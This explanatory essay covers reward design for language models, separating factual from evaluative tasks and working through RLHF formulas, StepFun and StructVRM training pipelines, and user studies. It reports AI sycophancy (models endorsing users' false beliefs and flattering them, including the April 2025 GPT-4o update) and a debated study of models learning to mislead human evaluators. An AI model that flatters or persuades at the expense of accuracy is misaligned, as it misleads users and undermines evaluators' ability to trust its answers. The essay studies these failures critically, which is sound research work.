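# Mistaking factual tasks for evaluative ones, and the reverse, in reward design: the costs and the standard of evidence

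## The designer's choice and the two errors

Developers first train a language model to predict text from a very large body of writing, which gives it knowledge and fluency but does not reliably make it answer well. Later they have it write answers, give each answer a score, and adjust the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The score is the reward, and reward design means deciding how to assign it.

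Part of that work is deciding what kind of task the model faces. A *factual task* has answers that are correct or incorrect regardless of what anyone thinks. An *evaluative task* is one on which informed people can disagree without any of them being mistaken, because they want different things or weigh considerations differently. Designers have a basic type of reward for each. An *answer-key reward* gives the model credit for matching one answer that someone has designated as correct. An *approval reward* gives credit for answers that people prefer, or that another model predicts they would prefer. When the reward does not suit the task, training still runs and scores still rise, so the mistake is easy to miss.

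### From comparisons to a trained model

An approval reward usually comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard procedure. Developers start with a model already tuned on good example answers. The model produces two answers to the same prompt, and a human rater picks the better one. The developers use many such picks to fit a *reward model*, a second model that predicts which answer people would prefer and gives each answer a single score. They then train the language model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. Comparisons are popular because judging is much easier than writing, as Lambert points out in *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF. A person who could not write a good answer can often still pick the better of two.

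Two formulas describe this procedure. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952, links the raters' choices to the scores. Write r(A) for the reward of answer A. Then

log [ P(raters prefer A) / P(raters prefer B) ] = r(A) − r(B)

The log-odds that a rater prefers answer A to answer B equal A's reward minus B's. If 80 raters in 100 prefer A, the odds are 4 to 1 and the reward gap is log 4, about 1.39. If they split evenly, the gap is zero. Adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the trained model, because only the gap matters.

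The other formula gives the result of training. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write it with β for *optimization pressure*, meaning how strongly training pushes the model toward high-scoring answers:

trained probability of an answer ∝ starting probability × exp(β × reward)

(The sign ∝ means "proportional to"; dividing by the total over all answers makes the probabilities sum to one. Rafailov and colleagues attach β to the penalty instead, so their β is the inverse of this one.) Real training algorithms approximate this ideal solution when they run close to convergence. Rafailov and colleagues propose a method that aims at the same solution without a separate reward model. Shapira and colleagues also analyse a shortcut in which the developer draws N answers and keeps the top-scoring one, and a larger N there has much the same effect as a larger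 β.

To see the two formulas together, suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, the starting model gives A with probability 0.2 and B with probability 0.8, and 80 percent of raters prefer A. Training multiplies the odds of A by exp(β × 1.39), which is 4 to the power β. At β = 1 the model gives A half the time. At β = 2 it gives A 80 percent of the time, matching the raters. At β = 3 it gives A 94 percent of the time, so a large enough β makes the model more one-sided than the raters.

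Neither formula contains a term for truth. Rafailov and colleagues note that developers may want a model to know about a misconception that half of all people hold, but do not want it to assert the misconception in half of its answers. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if the raters are split like the public and each picks the answer that matches their own belief, the reward gap is zero and training leaves the model's starting odds unchanged. If 60 percent of the raters held the misconception, training would push the model toward it. In practice, accuracy is one of several things that influence what raters choose. Lambert lists helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length among the things that a reward model combines into one number, along with the rater's culture and the interface the rater used.

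The same formula works with an answer-key reward. If the designated answer gets a reward of 1 and every other answer gets 0, training multiplies the odds of the designated answer by exp(β), which is about 148 at β = 5. The reward depends entirely on the judgment of whoever wrote the key, and no longer on how many people would have chosen that answer.

### Four questions and two rewards

"What is 17 × 24?" is a factual question. The answer is 408, and a line of code can check whether each of the model's answers matches it.

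"Does this forty-thousand-line program contain a flaw that lets an outsider read its database?" is just as factual, because the flaw either exists or it doesn't. But a specialist may need weeks to find out, and two specialists who each spend an afternoon on it may disagree. In a *hard-to-verify task* like this one, an answer exists, but checking it is slow, expensive or currently impossible.

The extreme cases in that category are factual questions that nobody has resolved, such as whether there was ever life on Mars. A flat yes or no claims more than the evidence supports, so the right response for now is a *calibrated* probability. A model is calibrated if, for example, about 70 percent of the claims to which it gives a 70 percent probability turn out to be true. The question about Mars is factual because the planet's history does not depend on anyone's priorities, even though it looks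 like a matter of opinion when informed people give different probabilities.

Lambert's lecture includes an example of an evaluative task. He gave two well-known chatbots the prompt "Write me a short poem about an optimistic goldfish" and asked which result was better. One poem is in rhymed couplets, while the other is looser and plays on the fish's supposed three-second memory. A reader who likes regular verse and a reader who likes a joke can pick differently, and no further research would show that either was wrong. Lambert says developers use preferences when there is no right answer, and that seems to be the case for the goldfish poems.

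A question is *contested* when informed people persistently disagree about it. The Mars question and the goldfish poems can both produce such disagreement, so a designer cannot tell from the disagreement alone whether a question is factual or evaluative.

Crossing the true kind of a task with the reward that the designer assigns gives four cases.

| True kind of task | Approval reward | Answer-key reward |
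|---|---|---|
| **Factual** | *Treating fact as taste*: the model moves toward whatever the raters like, correct or not | Suitable, as long as the key is right |
| **Evaluative** | Suitable, as long as the raters resemble the people the model will serve | *Imposing one answer*: the model moves toward the key-writer's view, and other defensible answers become rare |

Treating a factual question as a matter of taste can produce *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to endorse what the user believes or wants to hear at the expense of accuracy or sound judgment. The opposite error, imposing one answer on a question of taste, has no equally established name, perhaps because the result looks like ordinary confidence.

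Each suitable pairing of reward and task works only under certain conditions, which differ between the pairings. Shapira and colleagues note that when a reward is supposed to track correctness directly, as with a proof checker, a bias toward wrong answers is best read as a fault in the checker's specification. When the reward comes from preferences, a bias reflects the people who supplied them. An engineer can repair a broken checker without asking anyone's opinion. But if raters like agreement, a reward model that favors it may be working perfectly, since it was built to predict their preferences.

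A designer can use an approval reward even for a factual question. To illustrate the format of preference data, Lambert uses a question about the capital of France. The rater sees two replies, "Paris" and a longer one which adds that the city has been the capital since 987 and is home to the Eiffel Tower, and prefers the longer one. Both replies name the right city, so the comparison rewards the added detail, including a date that the rater may never have looked up. The harm is slight for a question this easy, but a user who asked about the database flaw would have more to lose from a reply that was preferred for its detail.

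### How current pipelines sort tasks

Developers already use different kinds of reward for different tasks. In early 2026, the Chinese company StepFun released the weights of two models, *Step 3.5 Flash* and *STEP3-VL-10B*, with fairly detailed accounts of how it divided the tasks.

*Step 3.5 Flash* (StepFun Team, 2026) separates "verifiable" from "non-verifiable" rewards. Each verifiable prompt has its own checker. Fixed rules check logic, code and instruction following, and a model checks answers in science and mathematics. For non-verifiable prompts, a judge model compares each new answer with a fixed reference answer and estimates how likely the new one is to win. The team converts that estimate into a Bradley-Terry win rate and uses it as the reward, which makes it an approval reward with a model in place of human raters.

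*STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (StepFun Multimodal Intelligence Team, 2026) describes a similar division and gives more detail on how prompts are chosen. A prompt enters the verifiable set only if four independent checks by another language model all agree. The team also has its own model attempt each prompt 24 times and drops the prompts that it always solves or never solves. After 600 rounds of training on what remains, the model goes through 300 rounds of preference training. For that stage, the team takes prompts from its own pools and from public sites where users vote between chatbots, and selects "uncheckable" queries, those without a deterministic ground truth. The team's strongest internal models write the reference answers.

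Both divisions sort tasks by whether somebody can check the answer, which is different from whether an answer exists. *STEP3-VL-10B* blurs the two in its wording. It assigns verifiable rewards to tasks with "accessible" ground truth and preference rewards to generation where ground truth is "absent", which leaves no category for a task whose ground truth exists but is inaccessible. The arithmetic question goes to a checker and the goldfish poem to the judge, as they should. The question about the database flaw doesn't qualify as checkable, so if a user has typed something like it into one of those public sites, it can enter preference training beside the poem. This can happen without any engineer believing that software security is a matter of taste, because tasks that can't be checked go to preference training by default.

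*Step 3.5 Flash* likewise restricts its science data to unambiguous questions with unique, determinable solutions. This sensibly guards against bad answer keys, and it also keeps open scientific questions out of the part of training that rewards correct answers. If those questions appear in reinforcement learning at all, they are probably among the general prompts.

Both StepFun papers guard against part of this. *Step 3.5 Flash* gives zero reward to answers in its preference branch that contain fabricated citations or overconfident claims. *STEP3-VL-10B* adds penalties for unjustified certainty, to encourage the model to express doubt where a question is ambiguous or underspecified. These rules make sense only if non-verifiable prompts contain matters of fact. A penalty on overconfidence can stop the model from claiming that Mars certainly had life, but it doesn't reward the model for saying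 70 percent rather than 40 when the evidence supports 70, as calibration requires.

*StructVRM* (Zhang and colleagues, 2025), from ByteDance's research group, Seed, sorts exam problems into verifiable, hard-to-verify and non-verifiable. "Hard-to-verify" covers answers with several parts that may be partly correct, such as a question with many blanks, and "non-verifiable" covers answers that a grader must compare by meaning because the wording can vary. This split does not fill the gap, because both labels concern the form of the answer and every problem has a reference solution. In the real exam data that Zhang and colleagues examined, 62.88 percent of questions were verifiable by simple matching, and the other 37.12 percent fell into the two remaining groups.

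For those two groups, Zhang and colleagues trained a grading model on more than 200,000 examples. It scores each sub-question 0 or 1 against the reference, and the reward is the average of those scores. On a test set, it agreed with human experts 96.83 percent of the time. This extends the answer-key reward to factual tasks that would otherwise have gone without one. One company can therefore call a task "non-verifiable" and still give it an answer key, while another uses the same word for tasks it sends to a preference judge. The exam items also include "open-ended subjective questions." A standard answer does no harm when such a question asks for an explanation of a chemical reaction, but it imposes one answer when the question asks what a poem achieves.

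Their sorting is stranger outside the exam problems. In their general training data, they group general-knowledge questions with conversation and creative writing, apart from the verifiable sets, and they score the general prompts with a general reward model. So a question with a known, easily checked answer apparently gets the same kind of reward as a short story.

How a prompt is sorted can also change how strongly training optimizes for reward. Zhang and colleagues set the penalty for drifting from the starting model to 0.00001 on general prompts, to limit exploitation of the reward model, and to zero on verifiable ones. That penalty is 1/β in the formula above, so both settings imply enormous optimization pressure in the ideal case. Actual training stops far short of that, and its length matters as much as the penalty. Still, the designers trust the checker enough to remove the penalty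 entirely, which is reasonable for arithmetic but much less so for an essay question with an answer key.

Like these companies, Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) sort rewards by method. Their survey of over 250 papers, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, groups rewards by whether the score comes from a learned model, a fixed rule, or the trained model itself. They judge RLHF good for broad qualities such as helpfulness but ill-suited to rigorous reasoning. This advice is useful, but the designer first has to identify which kind of task they have.

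### A scale based on what the rater must draw on

*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) approaches the problem through data labeling, using a scale from Potter and Levine-Donnerstein (1999). *Manifest content*, at one end, is on the surface for anyone to observe, such as how often the name Susan occurs in a document. *Latent pattern content*, in the middle, covers tasks that guidelines can define well but that still leave some reasonable disagreement, as when an image is ambiguous. *Latent projective content*, at the other end, requires raters to consult their own background and beliefs, for instance to say whether a remark is sexist.

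Disagreement between raters means different things at different points on the scale. If two people count different numbers of Susans, one of them has made a mistake, and Kraus and Kroll call such variation noise, to be minimised. Toward the other end of the scale, they treat disagreement as signal that researchers should keep, though they warn that some of it will still be error. Their example is a classifier for evaluative religious speech. Raters should agree almost unanimously that "Easter is a Christian holiday" is a statement of fact and that a sentence ranking religions by peacefulness is evaluative. Kraus and Kroll expect raters to divide, partly by geography and background, over a remark about suffering men that ends "Bless them!"

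This is closer to the distinction a reward designer needs, because it concerns what settles the answer, not whether software can check it. Kraus and Kroll retell a story that shows the risk of imposing one answer. In it, researchers classified television violence under rules strict enough to produce high agreement, and ended up with *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime show *Walker, Texas Ranger*. The raters agreed because the rules left them no room to disagree, and few viewers would have recognised the result.

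However, the scale is weak in the middle. Kraus and Kroll hold that tasks stop having a single true label as they move away from the observable end. That is plausible for sexist language but doubtful for a blurred photograph of an animal, since a particular animal stood in front of the camera and a sharper picture would show which. The database flaw raises the same difficulty. It is not visible on the surface, and specialists rely on differing training and experience to look for it, so it would fall nearer the subjective end of the scale, and their disagreement would count as signal. A fact that is hard to see can therefore be mistaken for an evaluative matter here too, though for a different reason than in the StepFun pipelines.

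## What goes wrong when a factual task is rewarded by approval

A user asks a chatbot whether muscle can turn into fat when people stop exercising, and adds that they think it can but aren't sure. The chatbot could say they are basically right and describe the body converting one tissue into the other, or it could explain that muscle cannot become fat, although some of it may waste away. Shapira and colleagues use these two responses to illustrate sycophancy. The question has a right answer, but a designer who scores the responses by approval records only which one the rater liked.

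Some raters will prefer a false answer that agrees with the user over a true one that doesn't. They may know it is false but think it kinder to the user, or they may share the user's misconception and think it is correct. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) found early evidence of this bias in human preference data. Raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, even when truthfulness and other qualities were controlled for. The paper also found that models gave up correct answers when challenged by a user. These findings left open how bias in the ratings gets into the model, and whether training reproduces or amplifies it.

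### From the ratings to the reward

Shapira and colleagues sort the answers that the starting model might give to a prompt like this into agreeing and correcting ones. When a rater compares two agreeing answers, the choice shows which kind of agreement they like better. Only a comparison between an agreeing answer and a correcting one bears directly on whether agreement pays. So the measure of rater bias, B, is an average over these mixed pairs:

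B = average of log [ P(raters prefer the agreeing answer) / P(raters prefer the correcting answer) ]

If the raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry model, and the reward model has enough data and capacity to learn them, then

B = average reward of agreeing answers − average reward of correcting answers

A positive B therefore means that the reward model pays more, on average, for endorsing the false belief.

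Agreeing answers can get a lower average reward than correcting ones even when raters prefer them in most comparisons, because log-odds give a lot of weight to lopsided comparisons. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers beat the correcting ones 60 percent of the time, and the tenth is so fawning that it wins only 1 percent of the time. Agreeing answers then win 54 percent of all mixed comparisons, yet B is about −0.1 and the average reward slightly favors correction.

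Real raters also don't fit the model perfectly. They may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which no set of single scores can reproduce. For that case Shapira and colleagues prove a weaker result:

reward gap ≥ B − ε / (δ(1 − δ))

Here ε is the reward model's average error in predicting the raters' choices on mixed pairs, and the true and predicted probabilities of those choices all lie between δ and 1 − δ. With ε = 0.02 and δ = 0.1, the deduction is about 0.22, so a bias of 1 still guarantees a gap of at least 0.78.

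The bias favors whatever the user believes. If one user thinks muscle turns into fat and another thinks fat turns into muscle, raters can lean toward agreeing with both. Collecting prompts from both sides of an issue therefore doesn't cancel the bias, and the reward model can still learn that agreement is good in general. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but do not test, that the bias is worst when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, since that person is sure to share the misconception.

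### From the reward to the model

To see what training does with the gap, let A equal 1 for an agreeing answer and 0 for a correcting one. The result that Shapira and colleagues prove uses covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to be high together:

trained agreement rate − starting agreement rate = Cov(A, exp(β × reward)) / Z

The covariance runs over the starting model's own answers, and Z is the average of exp(β × reward) over those answers. In words, training makes the model endorse the false belief more often exactly when the agreeing answers among those it already gives tend to have the larger exponential weights. When β is small, the expression simplifies. Writing p for the starting agreement rate,

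change ≈ β × Cov(A, reward) = β × p(1 − p) × (average reward of agreeing answers − average reward of correcting answers)

For weak optimization pressure, then, agreement increases whenever

average reward of agreeing answers > average reward of correcting answers

Suppose that 73 percent of raters prefer the agreeing answer. The reward gap is then log(73/27), or about 1. Assume for simplicity that all agreeing answers have the same reward, that all correcting answers do too, and that the starting model endorses the false belief 20 percent of the time, which is odds of 0.25. Training at β = 2 multiplies these odds by exp(2), about 7.4, which gives odds of 1.85 and an agreement rate of 65 percent. If 73 percent of raters had preferred the correction instead, training would have divided the odds by 7.4 and the agreement rate would have dropped to 3 percent.

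| Optimization pressure β | Agreement rate if 73% of raters prefer agreement | Agreement rate if 73% of raters prefer correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (before training) | 20% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 29% | 13% |
| 1 | 40% | 8% |
| 2 | 65% | 3% |
| 4 | 93% | 0.5% |

The small-β approximation gives a rise of 32 points at β = 2, but the exact rise is 45. By β = 4, training has amplified the raters' lean.

The effect of training also depends on the factor p(1 − p), which is small when the starting model almost always or almost never endorses the belief. If the model endorses it once in a thousand answers, β = 2 raises that to about seven in a thousand, which is still rare. If it endorses the belief half the time, the same training raises that to 88 percent. A capable model's answers about muscle and fat are likely to be consistent. Its answers about whether a forty-thousand-line program contains a security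 flaw are less likely to be, so approval rewards probably do more damage on hard-to-verify tasks, even if the raters are no more biased than they are on easy ones.

Strong optimization can have a different effect from weak optimization, because exp(β × reward) favors the few highest-scoring answers more as β grows. Suppose every agreeing answer earns 1, nineteen in twenty correcting answers earn 0, and the twentieth, an unusually clear one, earns 3. Agreeing answers still earn more on average, 1 compared with 0.15. If 20 percent of answers agree before training, training at β = 1 raises that share to 26 percent, but training at β = 2 lowers it to 8 percent. A rare and very popular agreeing answer could cause the opposite reversal. A designer therefore can't assume that a good result after light training will survive heavier training.

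### How often the reward favors agreement

None of this shows how common a positive gap is. Shapira and colleagues measured it on factual questions from a test set that Sharma and colleagues had built. The set draws on TruthfulQA, a collection of questions that people often get wrong, and on the trivia set TriviaQA. Some prompts included a wrong guess from the user. In others, the user doubted the model's answer and asked whether it was sure.

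For each prompt they generated 128 answers, instructing a model to support the user's stance in 64 and to put accuracy first in the other 64. They scored all the answers with publicly available reward models that other developers had trained on human comparisons. The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts. This share was similar across question sets and across three reward models whose sizes differed by more than a factor of ten. It was slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer.

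So the reward favored the truth on most of these prompts. Approval and accuracy often go together when raters know the subject, and trivia answers are among the easiest facts to know. The share of prompts where the reward favors the truth would probably be lower for questions raters can't check, but the experiment can't show this, because measuring that share requires knowing the right answers.

Shapira and colleagues also point out a weakness in this number. The instruction to agree may have produced a warmer or more confident style, and the reward models may have been rewarding that style. They did not control for length or sentiment strength. The reward models were also small, with at most about 7 billion parameters, and companies often use much larger ones.

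A further test asked whether the tilt predicts what optimization does. They split the prompts by whether the reward favored agreement or correction, then kept the top-scoring of N answers that a different model gave to each prompt. The theory for this shortcut resembles the earlier result:

change in agreement rate = N × Cov(A, U^(N−1))

U is the share of the starting model's answers that score no higher than the given one. If the agreeing fifth of a model's answers outscored all the others, the highest-scoring of N sampled answers would be an agreeing one 59 percent of the time at N = 4 and 89 percent at N = 10.

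On prompts where the reward favored agreement, sycophancy rose as N grew, and on the other prompts it fell. Some match was to be expected, because the same reward model was used to measure the tilt and to pick the winning answers. But the test also showed that a tilt measured on answers written on request carried over to another model's ordinary answers. Shapira and colleagues also found that a publicly available model was more sycophantic after full preference training than before it.

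### A penalty for agreeing with false beliefs

If raters lean toward agreement and a developer cannot retrain the raters, the developer can change the reward. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest change that stops training from making sycophancy worse. When the user's belief is false, subtract a penalty λ from the reward of every answer that agrees with it, where

λ = max { 0, (1/β) × log(m₁ / m₀) }

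Here m₁ is the average of exp(β × reward) among agreeing answers, and m₀ is the same average among correcting answers. In the worked example, λ is 1, the size of the reward gap, and the trained model's answers agree with the false belief 20 percent of the time, the same rate as before training. If the reward already favors correction, the penalty is zero.

"Smallest" here means that, of all the models that agree with the false belief no more often than the starting model, this one is closest to the model ordinary training would have produced, measured by KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The penalty doesn't change the ranking within each group, so a clear correction still ranks above a muddled one. It also leaves the original 20 percent rate of agreement in place, since the aim is only to prevent an increase.

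Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with this penalty. They cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who subtracted an agreement score from the reward and found less sycophancy when selecting the best of N answers. Training with such a penalty requires an automatic detector of agreement, which is hard to build because an answer can endorse a belief through framing or selective emphasis. Training against a flawed detector may also teach the model to agree in ways that the detector misses.

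The condition "when the user's belief is false" is the larger requirement, because someone has to decide which beliefs are false and whether a given belief can be false at all. In the experiment, the question sets' answer keys determined this. Even there, one of the prompts that Shapira and colleagues display asks for the model's favorite color, with the user suggesting blue. They label it a subjective preference question, yet it appears in a collection meant for false beliefs. A designer could defend a key that says a language model has no favorite color, but would have to make that argument before applying the penalty.

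Wrongly marking a belief as false can seriously distort the model's answers. Suppose the user's belief is true, the starting model confirms it 80 percent of the time, and raters have no preference either way. If the designer marks the belief as false and applies a penalty of 1 for confirming it, training at β = 2 cuts the confirmation rate to 35 percent. On an evaluative question, marking one of several defensible views as false would train the model to contradict people who hold it.

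The penalty seems to offer little in the case of the program with the possible security flaw. A designer who knows the program is unsafe can punish the model for agreeing with a user who thinks it is safe, but could equally well reward the correct answer. The best defense of the method is that it might generalize. A developer could apply one shared penalty to thousands of prompts with known answers and hope the model learns to stop deferring to users on questions nobody has checked. Shapira and colleagues derive such a penalty, but their mathematics doesn't establish whether the habit would transfer to unchecked questions, which is an empirical matter.

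### Answers that persuade

A rater who can't check an answer may approve it because it is well argued, as well as because it agrees with them. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) reported that ordinary training can teach a model to exploit this. In one task, the model chose between two answers to questions about a long story and argued for its choice, and in another it wrote computer programs. After training, it was better at convincing human evaluators but no better at the tasks. Other papers have often cited this as a case of deception that nobody intended.

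Researchers who wanted to build on the work then examined its code and found that the setup cut each story to 482 tokens, or word fragments, although the model could read 4,096. For most questions, the remaining text didn't contain enough information to find the answer. The reward model received the question, the options and the argument, but none of the story. In the researchers' rerun, the trained model picked the same letter about 98 percent of the time and then argued for it, which is a reasonable strategy when neither the model nor the judge has enough information to determine the answer.

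When a rerun gave both models the full story, used a newer model with room for it, and let that model reason before answering, accuracy rose along with the reward. Restoring the cuts to the story in this new setup lowered accuracy a lot but did not bring back the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy, so the cuts alone may not explain that pattern. The rerun covered only one version of the story task and did not repeat the study with human evaluators. In the programming task, the reward came from passing the two easiest tests for each problem, which is a weak automatic check, so the task provides little evidence about approval.

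Wen and colleagues replied that widely used training software often cuts long inputs, and that they withheld the story from the reward model on purpose because human raters rarely have time to read a long document. The second point has some merit, since a rater with an afternoon to judge the security of a large program can't read all of it either. But that doesn't justify hiding the story from the model being trained. A model given the whole program can describe it accurately, and in the repaired experiment, a model given the full story learned to be accurate more often. The critics accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but Wen and colleagues' paper is weak evidence of how strongly that incentive affects models in ordinary training.

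### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case from a real product is an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used ChatGPT model. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

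OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It had also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The company also says that user feedback can favor agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift.

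This fits the mechanism well. A thumbs-up comes from the person who wrote the prompt, the arrangement Shapira and colleagues expect to be worst. It isn't a clean test, though, because OpenAI changed several things at once and calls its explanation an early assessment. The behavior OpenAI describes also concerns feelings and decisions more than facts. But the reward applied to whatever users asked, and a thumbs-up doesn't show whether the user asked a factual question or wanted comfort.

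OpenAI's checks before release failed to stop the update. Its standard evaluations looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but no evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the positive results and later called this the wrong decision. The user trial partly measured thumbs-up ratings, which the new training also rewarded, so it was poorly suited to detecting a model that had become too good at earning them.

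### Effects on users

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied how sycophantic personal advice affects people. They first found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than human advisers did. They then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In one, 800 people described a real conflict from their own lives to a chatbot that either took their side or did not. Those who got the sycophantic version rated themselves about 25 percent more in the right and were about 10 percent less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the answers 9 percent higher in quality and were 13 percent more likely to say they would use the chatbot again.

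Designers should worry when approval goes up as judgment gets worse, as it did here. But judging who was at fault in a quarrel is not a factual task like the one about muscle. Cheng and colleagues chose the imagined conflicts in their other two experiments from cases where users of a Reddit forum had judged the person to be in the wrong, and such a majority verdict reflects particular norms. They also had no neutral condition, since the alternative chatbot disapproved of the user's actions, so some of the difference may come from the effect of criticism.

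*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) provides the closest evidence for factual tasks. It adapts a classic psychology task in which people try to discover a hidden rule behind a sequence of numbers and tend to test only examples that fit their current guess. When an AI supplied information shaped by the user's guess, people became more confident in that guess without getting closer to the true rule. An AI can do this without stating anything false, by choosing examples that agree with the user. Bo and colleagues (2025) also studied a task with right answers, a technical problem for novices. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) summarizes that study as showing that sycophantic help can keep users from correcting their misconceptions.

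Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) report more reassuring results in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. They gave 1,500 participants a mix of 30 economic and social decisions, some with correct answers and others that depended on the participant's preferences. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then talked to a chatbot. The chatbot was sycophantic, offering 63 percent more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. Even so, the conversation moved people away from that leaning on average, and on the tasks with correct answers it slightly improved accuracy, by 0.12 standard deviations. Of the 249 researchers they surveyed, 82 percent had predicted that the chatbot would push people further toward their initial leaning.

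That result compares having the chatbot with having none, and a biased adviser who knows a lot can still be better than no adviser. A reward designer chooses instead between this chatbot and the one that a better reward would have produced. For that choice, the more relevant result is that when Conlon and Schwardmann instructed the chatbot to be more sycophantic, it did less to move people away from their initial leaning.

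Their participants also found the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. Naveed and Fain similarly found that more sycophancy didn't always make users happier. They used instructions to create four versions of one model, ranging from one that put accuracy first to one that agreed with nearly everything, and had about 400 people use them to discuss policy questions or improve an email. Users rated the accuracy-first version as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, but the two sycophantic versions did no better than the model without special instructions. Naveed and Fain detected no difference between versions in people's tendency to change their opinions or in the quality of the finished emails.

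These ratings come from opinions and emails. Naveed and Fain measured accuracy separately, by having a simulated user argue repeatedly against the model's answers to factual questions from TruthfulQA. The accuracy-first version ended up correct 81.9 percent of the time, the ordinary model 59.6 percent, and the most sycophantic version 8.7 percent. Real users had found the ordinary model more satisfying than the accuracy-first version. If people judge factual conversations the same way, an approval reward would favor the ordinary model despite its lower accuracy.

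## What goes wrong when one answer is imposed on a contested question

Someone asks a chatbot whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. People disagree, and no jewelry expert could show that either side is wrong. Suppose that before training, the model recommends gold in half of its answers and silver in the rest.

An answer key openly ends this balance, because whoever writes it chooses for every user. If the designer assigns a reward of 1 to gold and 0 to silver, a model trained at β = 5 recommends gold more than 99 percent of the time.

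A designer who doesn't want that role can ask raters instead and fit a single reward model to all their votes. Suppose 60 percent of them choose gold and 40 percent choose silver. The reward gap is log(60/40), about 0.41. At β = 5, training multiplies the odds of gold by about 7.6, and the model recommends gold in 88 percent of its answers. Silver appears in only 12 percent, although 40 percent of raters chose it and nobody declared gold correct.

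| Optimization pressure β | Share of answers recommending gold, pooled votes (60/40) | Share recommending gold, answer key |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (before training) | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 60% | 73% |
| 2 | 69% | 88% |
| 5 | 88% | 99.3% |
| 10 | 98% | over 99.9% |

If the model starts out evenly split, training on pooled votes makes it more one-sided than the raters at any β above 1, even if the raters resemble the users perfectly. An approval reward is therefore not a safe default for evaluative tasks. It does little harm when the vote is nearly tied, since a 51/49 split at β = 5 gives gold only 55 percent of answers. But the reward gap grows with the majority. At 73/27 it reaches 1, the same as the answer key's, and with a larger majority the pooled votes move the model further toward one answer than the key does.

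One argument for giving everyone the popular answer is that it can satisfy more users than varying the answer at random. If 60 percent of users want a model to recommend gold and 40 percent want silver, a model that always recommends gold satisfies 60 percent of them. A model that recommends gold 60 percent of the time and silver the rest, without knowing who is asking, satisfies only 52 percent (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4).

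When a model always gives the majority's answer, the share of satisfied users doesn't show whether the same people are dissatisfied each time. Suppose people split 60/40 on each of ten questions, so that 60 percent are satisfied with each answer. If people's tastes on the ten questions are unrelated, the average user gets the answer they wanted six times, and few users get it every time or never. If the same 40 percent are in the minority on all ten, they never get the answer they wanted.

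When a reward favors one style, such as a particular answer length or kind of metaphor, different people probably lose out on different questions. A user who finds an answer too long can also see the problem and ask for a shorter one. Political and religious values tend to be correlated, so the same people can lose out repeatedly, and a user who has never met the opposing view may not notice that it is missing. Losing variety in style is therefore a different harm from losing representation of values, although the same reward can cause both.

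### What raters disagree about

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025, a different group from the *StructVRM* team) studied how often raters disagree and why. They obtained the individual ratings behind two datasets whose developers had previously released only combined ratings. In MultiPref, four people compared each pair of answers. In HelpSteer2, three to five people scored each answer's helpfulness from 1 to 5. They counted a pair as diverging if raters disagreed about which answer was better and at least one of them felt strongly. By this measure, preferences diverged on 39 percent of pairs in MultiPref and 24 percent in HelpSteer2.

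They read samples of the diverging pairs and noted the causes, often several for one pair. Length was the most common, noted in 38 percent of the sampled pairs from MultiPref and 44 percent of those from HelpSteer2. The necklace question is one of their examples. One reply gave 356 words of advice, and the other said in 53 words that it depends on the person. Formatting was a cause in 20 and 32 percent of pairs, and aesthetic taste in 14 and 22 percent. In about a fifth of cases, the prompt was open to more than one reading. In MultiPref, raters also often disagreed about whether and how a model should refuse a request.

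These causes are mostly matters of style, but 14 percent of the diverging pairs in MultiPref and 24 percent in HelpSteer2 involved errors in the answers. Raters can miss an error or disagree about how much it matters. Zhang and colleagues classed the split over another factual question as a disagreement about refusals. A user had asked, in odd lettering, what "Three x 9 minus s3v3n" equals. The answer is 20, but one reply claimed that nobody could evaluate the expression, and the other attempted an interpretation. The percentages are rough estimates because they come from small hand-coded samples and the three coders agreed only moderately.

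Zhang and colleagues next examined how reward models handle such pairs. Developers usually reduce the votes on each pair to a single majority label before training, which widens the gap in the necklace example. If three raters are drawn at random from a population that favors gold 60/40, the majority label is gold 65 percent of the time. A reward model trained on many such labels learns a gap of about 0.61 instead of 0.41, and a model trained with that reward at β = 5 recommends gold in about 95 percent of its answers.

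Training on every individual vote avoids this extra step, but Zhang and colleagues report that reward models still favored one answer on diverging pairs about as decisively as on agreed ones. The gap was somewhat smaller on diverging pairs for one model, which predicted helpfulness scores from combined ratings. It put the better-scoring answer 1.57 points ahead where raters agreed and 1.22 points ahead where they diverged, still well above the 0.86-point gap where most raters had called a tie.

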